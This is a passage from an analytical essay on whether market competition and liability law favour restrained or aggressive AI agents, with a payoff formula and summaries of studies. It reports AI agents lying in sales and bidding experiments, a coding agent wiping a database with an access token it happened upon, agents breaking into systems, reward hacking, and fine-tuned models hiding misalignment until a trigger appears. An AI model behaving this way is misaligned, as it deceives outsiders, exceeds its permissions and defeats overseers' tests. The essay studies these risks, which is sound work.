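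Herbosch's main adjustment concerns product liability. American law generally holds a manufacturer strictly liable for defects that arise in the factory, but liable for design defects only if it could reasonably have made the product safer. Courts would probably treat bad training as a design defect. Herbosch argues that they should treat poor training data more like a factory defect, so that victims wouldn't have to prove that the developer was careless.

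He also gives a reason not to make liability too strict. New technology can benefit people who never pay for it. If self-driving cars reduce accidents, for example, other road users will be safer. Developers can't charge those road users for that benefit, so if developers had to pay for all the harm they cause, they might give up on products that would do more good than harm.

This argument is strongest for a victim like Moffatt, who knew what had happened and whom to blame. Better rules on product defects won't help someone who can't find the agent's owner or who lost only eight cents. Herbosch acknowledges that when victims can't prove their cases, developers and users have less reason to prevent harm. But his proposals mostly make claims easier to prove once a victim has somebody to sue.

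Senator Josh Hawley thinks new legislation is necessary. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he argues that companies shouldn't be able to call their products out of control and also avoid responsibility for them. On October 1, 2026, he and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which addresses the problem of intent in hacking cases. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would cover operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. State attorneys general could also sue to stop them.

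The bill had not passed when Dickinson Wright reviewed it on November 9, and President Trump has repeatedly opposed new AI regulation. The bill would mainly raise two probabilities in the first table, that the law allows recovery and that somebody pursues the claim. If both doubled for break-ins, from 0.5 to 1 and from 0.3 to 0.6, λ would rise from 0.054 to 0.216. Victims would still have to find out whose agent it was. The bill also wouldn't help people who receive unwanted emails or deal with a dishonest sales agent, since neither involves hacking. A House Democrat has floated a broader draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers for damages (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

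The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. Victims don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that a defect in the product caused their harm. If the technology makes that excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it. Manufacturers can't use a contract to escape liability to victims.

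But the directive compensates only individuals, and only for certain losses, such as injury, damaged property and destroyed personal data. A company that pays for an investigation after an agent breaks into its servers can't claim under it, and neither can a customer whose only loss is money that a dishonest agent persuaded them to spend. When a claim succeeds, the manufacturer pays. The principal that told the agent to get results by any means may bear some of that expense only if the price of the agent goes up.

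## Which agents does the market favor when principals bear only part of the cost?

The market favors an aggressive agent whenever its aggression earns its principal more than the extra cost the principal bears. A simple formula gives the share of outsiders' losses that the principal must bear before restraint becomes more profitable, and several experiments with language models show what competition can lead to when principals bear none of those losses.

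### A formula for the principal's choice

Suppose principals can choose between a restrained agent and an aggressive one. Each agent earns its principal a gain, *B*, does some harm to the principal itself, *I*, and does external harm, *E*. With a returned share of λ:

principal's payoff = *B* − *I* − λ*E*

total for everyone = *B* − *I* − *E*

The total is correct only if the victims receive whatever the principal loses through λ, as they do with damages. If the loss benefits nobody, as when a mail service blocks the principal's legitimate mail, everyone together is even worse off.

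Write Δ for the aggressive agent's figure minus the restrained one's. The aggressive agent gives its principal the higher payoff when Δ*B* − Δ*I* is greater than λΔ*E*. If it also does more external harm, that means:

λ < (Δ*B* − Δ*I*) ÷ Δ*E*

Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Agent | Gain (*B*) | Harm to principal (*I*) | External harm (*E*) | Total for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
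| Restrained | 100 | 5 | 10 | 85 |
| Aggressive | 130 | 15 | 60 | 55 |

The aggressive agent earns 30 more, costs its principal 10 more and does 50 more in harm to outsiders. The threshold is therefore (30 − 10) ÷ 50, or 40%. A principal that bears less than that share of the external harm does better with the aggressive agent, although the principal and outsiders together are worse off by 30.

Now suppose that aggressive agents start with 10% of the market, and that each type's market share grows in proportion to its payoff.

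| Returned share (λ) | Restrained payoff | Aggressive payoff | Aggressive agents' market share after 13 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 115 | 57% |
| 0.05 | 94.5 | 112 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 92 | 97 | 18% |
| 0.4 | 91 | 91 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 89 | 79 | 2% |
| 1 | 85 | 55 | Under 0.1% |

At a λ of 0.05, close to the share of harm the law returned to principals under the previous section's invented odds, aggressive agents pass half the market in 13 rounds. Over those rounds, the average principal's payoff rises from about 96 to 103, while the total payoff for everyone, including outsiders, falls from 82 to 70 per principal. Someone who looked only at principals' payoffs would conclude that the market was working well. Raising λ to 0.3 delays the halfway point to round 42 but doesn't prevent it.

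### When the selection argument survives

Suppose the aggressive agent is also careless with its principal's affairs and does 40 of harm to the principal instead of 15. Its payoff is then 90 even if λ is zero, compared with 95 for the restrained agent. The market therefore favors the restrained agent even if the law doesn't help and no principal cares about outsiders. The selection argument holds whenever the aggressive agent's extra harm to its principal exceeds its extra gain.

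A provider can reverse this result without making the agent less aggressive. If better backups and an undo button reduce the principal's harm from 40 to 15, the aggressive agent's payoff rises from 90 back to 115, and principals switch to it. Each principal is then 20 better off than with the restrained agent, but everyone together is 30 worse off. The repairs that Replit and Railway made after their customers lost data were worth making, but repairs like these can remove a principal's only selfish reason for choosing a restrained agent.

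The market can also be right to choose the agent that does more harm. If the aggressive agent caused only 25 in external harm, its total value to everyone would be 90, compared with 85 for the restrained agent. The threshold would then be 20 ÷ 15, or 1.33, so even a principal that bore all the harm would choose the aggressive agent. The market chooses wrongly only when the threshold is below 1 and λ is below the threshold.

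The same calculation works for the examples in earlier sections, if the restrained agent simply doesn't do the harmful thing.

| Conduct | Principal's gain | Outsiders' loss | Returned share at which it stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering with a shared software package during an errand | $50 | $600,000 | Under 0.0001 |
| Sending bulk spam | $1 | $100 | 0.01 |
| Holding three spare restaurant tables | $15 | $180 | 0.08 |
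| Winning an account with a false claim | $200 | $700 | 0.29 |
| Fixing the price of water with a rival | $40 (both sellers) | $85 | 0.47 |
| Sending four extra requests a minute to a full server | 3.9 cents | 7.9 cents | 0.49 |

The most wasteful conduct can be deterred by returning the smallest share of the harm, λ, to the principal. If λ were 0.05 for every kind of conduct, nobody would gain by tampering with packages or sending spam, though the other four kinds would still be profitable. But λ tends to be lowest where a harm is spread over many people, as with spam and tampered packages. Very wasteful conduct can therefore persist even though a tiny penalty would end it.

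### Selection for a trait that nobody priced

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe how aggressive agents could spread through training, which reinforces whatever scores well, and through developers' decisions about which models to replace, as well as through principals' choices. They think competition could select for dispositions such as aggression and dishonesty, particularly when an agent's success depends on outperforming others, though they call this plausible and don't claim to have shown it. For example, if a company rewards whichever of two sales agents books more meetings, one could win by filling the other's calendar with fake appointments. Hammond and colleagues leave open whether agents rewarded for relative performance are more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for absolute performance.

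A small experiment shows how this kind of selection can work without any agent intending it. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 agents the same problem each round, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

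In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 units for each wrong answer, so they had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In another, wrong answers were free, but agents paid one unit for every token they wrote. A new agent replaced each bankrupt one, using a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents never learned the rules or how they were doing, so they couldn't plan around either. A comparison version had no money and replaced two agents at random each round. The researchers ran each version ten times, for 25 rounds each time.

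| Version | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the token market because agents that wrote less stayed solvent longer, and the model needs to write out its working to get such problems right. No rule rewarded wrong answers. The surviving prompts included phrases such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder. Accuracy rose under random replacement, though not by a statistically significant amount, so rewording alone doesn't explain the collapse.

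A wrong answer in the token market harms whoever relies on it, a harm for which λ is zero in the formula. In the market with fines, by contrast, when agents paid heavily for their errors, competition produced careful agents, as the selection argument predicts.

The experiment tested only carelessness, not aggression, and it used one model, with no trade or conversation between agents. Pilgrim and colleagues also deliberately chose two traits they knew were linked. A real customer would soon stop using a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten, so the result applies best to errors that customers can't see or that harm someone else.

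A more direct test of the threshold would charge for tokens and vary the fine for wrong answers. The researchers suggest trying markets that price both, and their final averages allow a rough prediction. A careful agent writes 283 more tokens per answer than a silent one and makes 0.84 fewer errors. If each token cost one unit, the fine would have to exceed about 337 units before careful agents did better, so a market with a fine of 100 would still favor silent agents.

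### Whether deception wins business

Deception spreads in the way the formula describes only if it increases the principal's gain. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does, using agents that competed for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile describing its true abilities, costs and timelines. A client agent chose the winner from the bidders' public statements, and an auditor that could see the profiles counted the false claims. After a session, the bidder reviewed it, drew a lesson and rewrote its own instructions once.

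The researchers tested six models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the instructions did not mention deception, the average win rate rose from about 6% to 37% after the rewrite. The share of the bidders' turns containing deception rose from 48% to 63%.

The extra lies may not be why the bidders won more contracts, since they had already told at least one falsehood in 84 to 94% of sessions when they were winning almost nothing. Reviewing a session could also have taught them to answer the client's questions better. When the researchers steered the rewriting toward honesty, Gemini won every contract, although the auditor still counted more than five deceptive claims per session from both Gemini and Kimi K2.

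The better evidence that deception helps agents win contracts comes from reusing the rewritten instructions in nine new scenarios. Gemini and Qwen won every contract in those scenarios with instructions steered toward deception, while Qwen won only 67% with instructions steered toward honesty. An agent can exaggerate its experience to any client, but to pitch honestly it needs a real strength that suits the job.

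Nobody in these scenarios had to deliver the work, so the client couldn't discover that the winner was incompetent, demand its money back or warn others. This made λ zero by design. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation may not capture the long-term effects of reputation. They also studied individual agents revising themselves, not a market in which deceptive agents displaced honest ones.

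Training can have a similar effect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write competing sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon. Twenty simulated customers chose the pitch they preferred, and El and Zou trained each model on the winning pitches. In one variant, the models also learned to predict the customers' comments. The models were instructed to stay truthful throughout.

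When El and Zou included the comments in training, the trained Llama's pitches beat the untrained Llama's in 55.9% of comparisons. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's descriptions, in 520 of 925 comparisons. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. One pitch from a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the listing didn't mention silicone.

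The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The trained Llama produced about three more misleading pitches per thousand, and it won 59 more comparisons per thousand than an even split would give. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something other than lying, presumably better writing.

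Even those three extra pitches are uncertain. A model checked the pitches three times, and in two of those checks the rate of misrepresentation was the same before and after training. The evidence was stronger when El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated customers described by demographic facts such as age and income. Llama's rate of misrepresentation rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, and all three checks showed an increase.

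The effects were larger when the models wrote social media posts about news articles. After training with comments, Qwen's posts won 57.5% of comparisons, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. A company that measured only engagement would miss the rise in disinformation.

### Why a principal may leave its agent unchecked

A principal can also get more restraint by checking the work of the agent it already has. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a theoretical paper, models why many principals won't. In the model, the cost of checking a task is the checker's wage multiplied by how long a mistake takes to show up, divided by the checker's experience. A company uses an agent once the agent costs less than a worker, whether or not anyone can afford to check the result. One of the paper's examples is code that passes every test but contains a hidden security flaw.

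Suppose checking a piece of code costs a company $80 and prevents expected losses of $50 to the company and $500 to outsiders. Skipping the check saves the company $30 but leaves the company and outsiders together $470 worse off. The company would pay for the check if it bore more than 6% of the outsiders' loss.

The paper also predicts that checking will become more expensive, because people learn to judge work by doing it. If agents take over half the routine work and nobody trains in another way, human experience in the model eventually halves and the cost of a check doubles to $160. The company would then check the code only if it bore at least 22% of the outsiders' loss, even though the check would still save $390 overall.

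Using another AI to do the checking would be cheaper. But if the two models have similar blind spots, the second will tend to approve the first one's mistakes, and the company will deploy more agents because it thinks they are safe.

Unlike the experiments, this theory doesn't depend on agents becoming more deceptive. An ordinary agent with an ordinary error rate can do increasing harm to outsiders because its principal has less and less reason to check its work. The theory doesn't estimate the size of the harm, and it leaves a full mathematical treatment of competition between firms to a later version. The liability rules it recommends would give companies a reason to check more, but the paper warns that insurers can't price the risk until companies report incidents in a standard way, and that private insurers may be unable to cover the largest risks.

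### Could outsiders pay for restraint?

If bargaining were free, the market would end up with the restrained agent at any λ, by Coase's argument. In the original example, with a λ of 0.05, a principal gives up 17.5 by switching to that agent, while outsiders gain 47.5, net of the compensation they would no longer receive. Both sides would be better off if outsiders paid the principal any amount between those two figures to switch.

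A bargain like this is realistic when there is one victim who already deals with the principal. A supplier tired of a buyer's aggressive purchasing agent could offer a small discount in return for a limit on how often the agent reopens negotiations. With more victims, the cost of organizing them soon uses up the gain. If the figures are in dollars and bringing each victim into the deal costs $1, organizing 30 victims would use up the $30 total gain. If victims had agents to negotiate for them at a cent each, the gain would cover 3,000 victims, still far fewer than the 50,000 people on the sales agent's mailing list.

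Victims also have to know whose agent is about to harm them before they can pay the company to restrain it. And if companies can collect such payments, some will deploy aggressive agents just to be paid to stop.

### Principals and customers who care about outsiders

Many people would turn down a profit that came from harming strangers. The formula can include this by adding a weight, *c*, for how much the principal cares about outsiders' losses compared with its own:

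payoff = *B* − *I* − (λ + *c*)*E*

With a λ of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.4, *c* has to be above 0.35, which means the principal must be willing to give up more than 35 cents to save strangers a dollar. Some people would do this gladly, especially if they could see the victims.

A considerate household can keep using a restrained agent indefinitely, but a considerate company that does so can lose business to its competitors. Suppose 30% of companies use restrained agents on principle and earn 94.5, while the rest earn 112. If companies grow in proportion to what they earn, the considerate ones have only 4.5% of the market after 13 rounds, even though none of them has switched agents.

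Customers might reward a company for being considerate, and the business it gains or loses as a result would raise λ. But they first have to know what the company's agent does. The people who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions were comparing two texts, and a false detail can make a description more attractive. El and Zou note that real users can look things up and penalize made-up details, which might weaken the effect El and Zou found.

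There may also be a market for proof of good behavior. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that as AI output becomes cheap, people will pay extra for evidence of where something came from and who or what made it. But most of that evidence would protect the buyer. A company might pay to know that its new software is sound without paying to know whether the agent that wrote it overloaded a stranger's website.

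AI providers can refuse jobs that might harm outsiders, even when their customers don't care about the harm. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on election messages, OpenAI's system blocked the job. They found no comparable restriction on training models to sell products or attract attention on social media.

### Slow and noisy selection

Real markets adjust more slowly than the one in the example, because companies sign annual contracts and employees get used to a tool. Hammond and colleagues consider the speed at which successful behavior spreads crucial for predicting what happens. If only a tenth of the market in the example responds to payoffs each round, aggressive agents need about 125 rounds to reach half of it, or 31 years if a round is three months. Both agents would be replaced long before then.

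Luck also makes it hard for principals to tell which agent is better. The aggressive agent's average monthly payoff is 17.5 higher, but if each agent's monthly payoff has a standard deviation of 60, the aggressive agent would do better than the restrained one in only about 58% of months. Over a year, it would come out ahead about 76% of the time. Many principals would therefore pick the restrained agent even though it is less profitable, but more would pick the aggressive one, so the market would still drift toward aggression.

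This objection also weakens the selection argument. If principals are too slow or confused to switch to a profitable aggressive agent, they will be equally slow to abandon one that harms them.

Providers can change an agent's behavior much faster than customers can switch agents, because one round of training affects every copy of a model. For example, Claude's willingness to join cartels changed from one version to the next. The result depends largely on what providers train for. If they train on customers' ratings or renewals, they may quickly reproduce the market's preferences.

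The result also depends on the model that selection starts with. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) in which agents repeatedly decided whether to cooperate and passed successful strategies to later generations. Claude agents cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 agents started at around 70% and declined, while Gemini agents often stayed below 60%. Competition therefore doesn't always erode good behavior, though Pilgrim and colleagues point out that the experiment had no control without selection, so differences in how the models rewrite strategies might explain some of the gap. The agents in this game could also benefit later from one another's cooperation, whereas a stranger has no such way to reward someone for not sending them an unwanted sales email.

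### Aggression that earns the principal nothing

If pushing harder brings in no extra money and costs the principal something, the market favors the restrained agent at any λ. Some evidence suggests that aggression often fails in this way. In one part of their study, Ying and colleagues let pairs of bidders question each other over several turns, without rewriting the bidders' instructions. Explicit permission to deceive lowered the win rate in six of seven pairings and left it unchanged in the other. When Kimi K2 faced Qwen, the reported win rate fell from 80% to 66% with permission, even as the share of turns containing deception rose from 36% to 62%. Sellers in Project Deal who asked their agents to bargain hard didn't clearly gain from it either.

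Success does not always require more harm. After training, Llama's social media posts became somewhat more popular, winning 52.4% of comparisons, while the share containing disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

These results are good news, but they don't guarantee that useless aggression will disappear, because principals choose whole agents rather than individual acts. An agent that never gives up might finish more work because it tries several ways around each obstacle, and one of those ways might be using somebody else's password. Using the password may add nothing to the principal's profit, but the persistence does, and the principal gets both together. Similarly, in the token market, nobody wanted wrong answers, but they came with the brevity that kept agents solvent.

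Suppose a provider reduces the aggressive agent's external harm from 60 to 10, while its gain stays at 130 and its harm to the principal stays at 15. The combined payoff to the principal and outsiders rises by 50. But if the principal bears only 5% of the external harm (λ = 0.05), the principal's own payoff rises by just 2.5, from 112 to 114.5. Principals won't buy the improved agent if it costs over 2.5 more.

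Sometimes a harmful trait appears without any noticeable benefit. In El and Zou's sales experiment, training on the winning pitches alone left Qwen's success rate almost unchanged but raised misrepresentation from 0.91% to 1.43%. A company would have no reason to want this change and little reason to look for it, since its sales figures would be the same as before.

### What happens when aggressive agents become common

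So far we have assumed that an agent's gain stays the same however many principals use it, but often the gain shrinks as more of them do. A clever sales email, for example, works better when few other companies are sending similar ones.

Suppose the aggressive agent's gain falls steadily as it spreads, from 130 when it is rare to 100 when everyone uses it, while the restrained agent still earns 100. With a λ of 0.05, the two payoffs are equal when aggressive agents have about 58% of the market. The market settles at that mix, and outsiders continue to bear most of the harm the aggressive agents cause.

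The outcome is worse if aggressive agents also spoil the market for restrained ones, as happens with junk email and overloaded servers. Suppose both types lose up to 30 as aggressive agents spread. An aggressive agent still earns 17.5 more than a restrained one throughout, so eventually every principal uses one and earns 82. Each would have earned 94.5 if all had stayed restrained, but a principal that switches back to a restrained agent alone earns only 64.5, so none does.

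At that point, the principals have a selfish reason to want rules that bind all of them. They might support a limit on emails per sender, for example, even if they cared nothing about the recipients. That reason depends on aggressive agents hurting one another's principals, so it disappears when the harm falls entirely on people outside the industry.

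## Do agents that protect their principals also spare outsiders?

The best remaining defense of the selection argument is that it may be hard to train an agent to show restraint toward its principal but not toward outsiders. The coding agent that wiped PocketOS's database used an access token it had come across by chance. A sales agent that logs in to a partner's customer database with a password nobody gave it has much the same habit of using credentials it wasn't given. If providers train this habit out because customers fear for their own data, the partner's data becomes safer too, without a lawsuit or a regulator.

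An agent's care for its principal doesn't protect outsiders if agents can learn to treat the two differently. A provider could then sell an agent that asks before deleting its principal's files but uses any password it finds to get into other people's systems.

### One disposition or two

The *one-disposition hypothesis* is that an agent's honesty, respect for permissions and readiness to ask before irreversible steps come from a general tendency that applies to everybody. The *two-disposition hypothesis* is that care for the principal and care for outsiders can vary separately.

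Suppose principals can choose among 100 agents, half of them careful with their principals and half careful with outsiders. The table gives invented counts of each type of agent under each hypothesis.

| | Careful with outsiders | Careless with outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Careful with the principal | One disposition: 45; two dispositions: 25 | One disposition: 5; two dispositions: 25 |
| Careless with the principal | One disposition: 5; two dispositions: 25 | One disposition: 45; two dispositions: 25 |

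Principals who consider only their own losses will reject every agent in the bottom row. If restraint toward principals and restraint toward outsiders are a single disposition, 45 of the 50 remaining agents are also careful with outsiders. If they are separate dispositions, only 25 of the 50 are, which is the same proportion as before the rejections, so outsiders are no better off.

Even if restraint is mostly one disposition, the five exceptions could spread. In the previous section's example, with a returned share of 0.05, an aggressive agent that did no more harm to its principal than the restrained agent does would have a payoff of 122, compared with 94.5 for the restrained agent. If such aggressive agents started with a tenth of the market, they would hold more than half of it in nine rounds. The defense therefore requires both a correlation among today's agents and that it be difficult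 or expensive for a provider to make an agent that is careful only with its principal.

### Habits that may not carry over

An agent that asks before an irreversible step asks its principal, so its caution protects outsiders only as far as the principal cares about them. A principal will say no to deleting the live database but may say yes to emailing 50,000 strangers, because the principal gets the meetings and the strangers lose the time. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that the person who grants permission is often not the person who needs a remedy. The study found clear effects on third parties in 30 of the items it examined, but those people rarely got any notice or a way to challenge what the agent did.

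Respect for permissions should carry over better to outsiders, as long as they have restricted access, for example by putting a password on a database. But an email inbox accepts whatever arrives, and a public website may answer every request until it slows down.

Claude Opus 5 invented rival offers in Vending-Bench despite Anthropic's favorable report on its honesty. Yet honesty ought to extend from principals to outsiders more easily than other traits, since a false statement is false whoever hears it.

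Human employees can be loyal to their employer and still harm outsiders. Volkswagen engineers wrote software that made diesel cars run cleaner in official tests than on the road, which helped the company sell cars at the expense of its customers and everyone who breathed the exhaust. Organizational psychologists call this "unethical pro-organizational behavior". Language models learn from text that people wrote, which must include many examples of loyal employees who treat outsiders badly.

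### When narrow training has broad effects

The strongest support for the one-disposition hypothesis comes from *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly on unrelated ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on nothing but insecure code. The model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated eradicating humanity. Insecure code mainly hurts the person who asked for it, but the model also began recommending harm to other people.

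According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a model trained on flawed code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a larger set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training presented the same code as material for a security course. The model therefore seems to have learned not just the flaws but something about the character of a programmer who slips them into other people's software.

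The paper also traces the effect to a small set of patterns in a model's internal activity. Four unrelated kinds of training share these patterns, and the model has them before any fine-tuning. Suppressing them throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model without fine-tuning raised it to as much as 45.4%. This is roughly what we would expect to find inside a model if the misalignment came from a single disposition.

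Reward hacking, where a model earns its reward without doing the intended task, can have the same effect. Domingues and colleagues cite a 2025 study of it by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which used the kind of reinforcement learning used to train commercial models. Reward hacking matters to the selection argument because providers have a commercial reason to prevent it, since customers don't want software that passes its tests without working. If providers succeed, they may also prevent some harm to outsiders.

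But the selection argument depends on good behavior spreading, and all these experiments show only bad behavior doing so. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's guide to Claude's behavior, says that even quite narrow training often has broad effects on a model's understanding of who it is. Its example also involves a bad lesson. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help with emotional topics, even when that didn't serve the person, it might conclude that it cares more about covering itself than about helping. Training an agent to protect its principal's files could teach it to be careful in general, or it could teach it that the principal's property is what matters.

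### How unevenly the effects spread

Emergent misalignment is also not inevitable. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-source models. The models mastered the training task before they became broadly misaligned, so stopping early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of their performance on the task. This is good for safety in general, but it weakens the defense of the selection argument, because a provider could train an agent in one profitable kind of harm and stop before its customers suffered any side effects.

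That might be harder with the large models behind most commercial agents, because the same study found a stronger effect in larger models. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters, while *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found the consistent cases in models with more than 200 billion.

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behavior, using 3,202 test items. They left out items from the same field as the training data, so a model trained on insecure code didn't get questions about malware. A score of 0 means fine-tuning changed nothing, and 1 means the behavior became as common as it could be. The table shows average scores for four of the models.

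| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination | Deception | Discrimination | Abusive content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.438 | 0.730 | 0.641 | 0.698 | 0.644 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.005 | 0.271 | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.162 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.011 | 0.001 | 0.425 | 0.014 | 0.046 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.005 | −0.001 | 0.000 |

Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up) mostly hurt the user, while discrimination and abusive content mostly hurt other people. Ministral became much worse on all four and Qwen3.8 on none, which fits the idea that a single disposition affects how a model treats both users and outsiders. But the pattern may only reflect how strongly the training affected each model. Ministral lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, and the training method may not have reached important parts of Qwen3.8.

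Gemma-4 fits the one-disposition hypothesis poorly, because it became more deceptive but otherwise hardly changed. Its deception score of 0.425 makes the change look bigger than it was, because the score is the increase in deception divided by the largest increase possible. The models already behaved deceptively on 46 to 70% of the deception tests before fine-tuning, so 0.425 means a rise of roughly 13 to 23 percentage points.

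Researchers usually summarize emergent misalignment with a single rate, based on eight questions from the original study. Across the 104 combinations of model and dataset, this rate correlated strongly with the average change in all the behaviors (0.84), which suggests a general tendency. But pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates still differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior 68% of the time. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes the misalignment as broad "yet uneven".

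Models can also learn to behave badly only in certain circumstances. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Dubiński and colleagues (2026) in which attempts to remove emergent misalignment only hid it. The models passed standard tests but misbehaved when the context contained a trigger. Such a model could presumably also learn to behave differently depending on whose property it is handling.

### How to test the two hypotheses directly

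None of these experiments separates harm to the principal from harm to outsiders. The closest comparison may be in *Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026), which tested safety filters rather than agents. These filters check each action an agent proposes and block the dangerous ones.

Zhang and Jiang's filter caught all 176 harmful scenarios in AgentHarm, a test in which someone uses an agent against third parties. It caught only 4 of 27 attacks in AgentDojo, where planted instructions turn an agent against its owner, for example to make it send the owner's money to a stranger. An ordinary language model without special rules scored about the same on both tests, 62.7% and 59.3%. Zhang and Jiang conclude that harm to owners isn't inherently harder to detect, and that the filter's fixed rules didn't suit the tools in AgentDojo.

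In this case the filter protected outsiders better than owners, the opposite of what critics of the selection argument fear. But Zhang and Jiang explain why a filter needs to know about the owner. Whether forwarding an email to a particular address is a leak depends on whether the owner trusts the recipient. A company that buys a filter will supply a list of its own files and trusted contacts, but it has less reason to find out what its suppliers consider confidential. So even an agent with a single general disposition could be safer for its principal than for everyone else.

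No well-known study seems to compare how the same agents treat their principals and outsiders when pursuing an open-ended goal. A good one would use pairs of tasks that differ only in who would be harmed. For example, an agent that runs out of disk space could finish its job by deleting a folder. The folder would belong to its principal in one version and to a partner firm in the other. Researchers could see whether models that spare the principal's folder also spare the partner's.

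A strong correlation wouldn't prove the one-disposition hypothesis, because a conscientious provider might have trained its models both to protect principals and to spare outsiders. The researchers should therefore take a model that deletes the folder 40% of the time, whether it belongs to the principal or the partner, and penalize it only for deleting the principal's. If its deletions of the partner's folder also fell to, say, 10%, that would support the hypothesis. If they stayed at 40%, the training would not have helped outsiders.

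The researchers could then imitate a less friendly market by rewarding the model for working faster, when the partner's folder slows it down, while still penalizing it for harming its principal. The amount of training it took before the model stopped sparing outsiders but still protected its principal would show how easily competition could have the same effect.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

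Providers can also train their models to treat outsiders well for the outsiders' own sake. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, lists preventing serious harm "to users or others" among its goals. Customers can't override its most basic rules, which mostly forbid conduct that could contribute to a catastrophe, physically hurt people or break the law.

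Within those limits, OpenAI gives the businesses that build on its models broad latitude. It justifies this with its own selection argument, that businesses that restrict their users too much "will be less competitive in an open market". Competition may well protect users, who can leave, but a stranger on a mailing list can't apply the same pressure because they aren't a customer.

One of OpenAI's other rules treats principals and outsiders alike. Under it, models should take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse. Its examples are sending an email, which could bother a stranger, and deleting a file, which probably belongs to the user. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents with incomplete instructions should fill in the details "while carefully controlling real-world side effects".

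Anthropic's document covers outsiders in more detail. Under it, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other side in a negotiation without representing its interests, and should basically never lie to anyone it interacts with. Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect other people. Claude should also consider how many people a harm affects, so in principle it should take into account a harm that takes eight cents' worth of time from each of fifty thousand people.

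Anthropic generally holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own initiative than for what somebody asked it to do. This suits open-ended goals, which let the agent choose the means.

Users still get firmer protection than outsiders. Anthropic lists things that Claude should do for users by default, regardless of what a business tells it, such as giving basic safety information when someone's life is at risk. Apart from a few absolute prohibitions, outsiders depend mostly on Claude's honesty and its judgment in each case. Anthropic also warns that Claude's behavior may not always match these ideals. The Claude models that lied to simulated suppliers broke the honesty rule.

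### More loyal agents could be worse for outsiders

Riedl and Desai think computer science has neglected both loyalty and third parties, though they base this on how researchers define agents and train models, not on a count of published work. Companies generally train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, which makes sense for a chatbot because its conversations usually involve no third party. In 2025, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they wrote that this training was already making it increasingly unlikely that an agent with an innocent goal would choose a plan that openly harms its user or anyone else.

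One proposal is to add disclosure and loyalty to the agents' training. Disclosure would help outsiders directly, because an agent would say that it is an AI and identify whom it represents. A restaurant, for example, could accept a booking from a regular customer's agent and turn away a bot that resells tables.

Loyalty to a principal might make an agent less likely to spare outsiders. Riedl and Desai would train agents to be loyal to the principal except when that would break the law. They imagine an agent that has to buy a phonograph for under $500 and finds two sellers with identical products. The agent chooses the more expensive seller because that seller has promised to help end animal cruelty. They say this would be disloyal under agency law because the agent has put its own values ahead of its principal's money.

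Most principals would probably prefer an agent that bought the cheaper phonograph. But an agent trained to ignore every outside interest that the law doesn't protect would also have no reason to hold back from sending 50,000 lawful emails.
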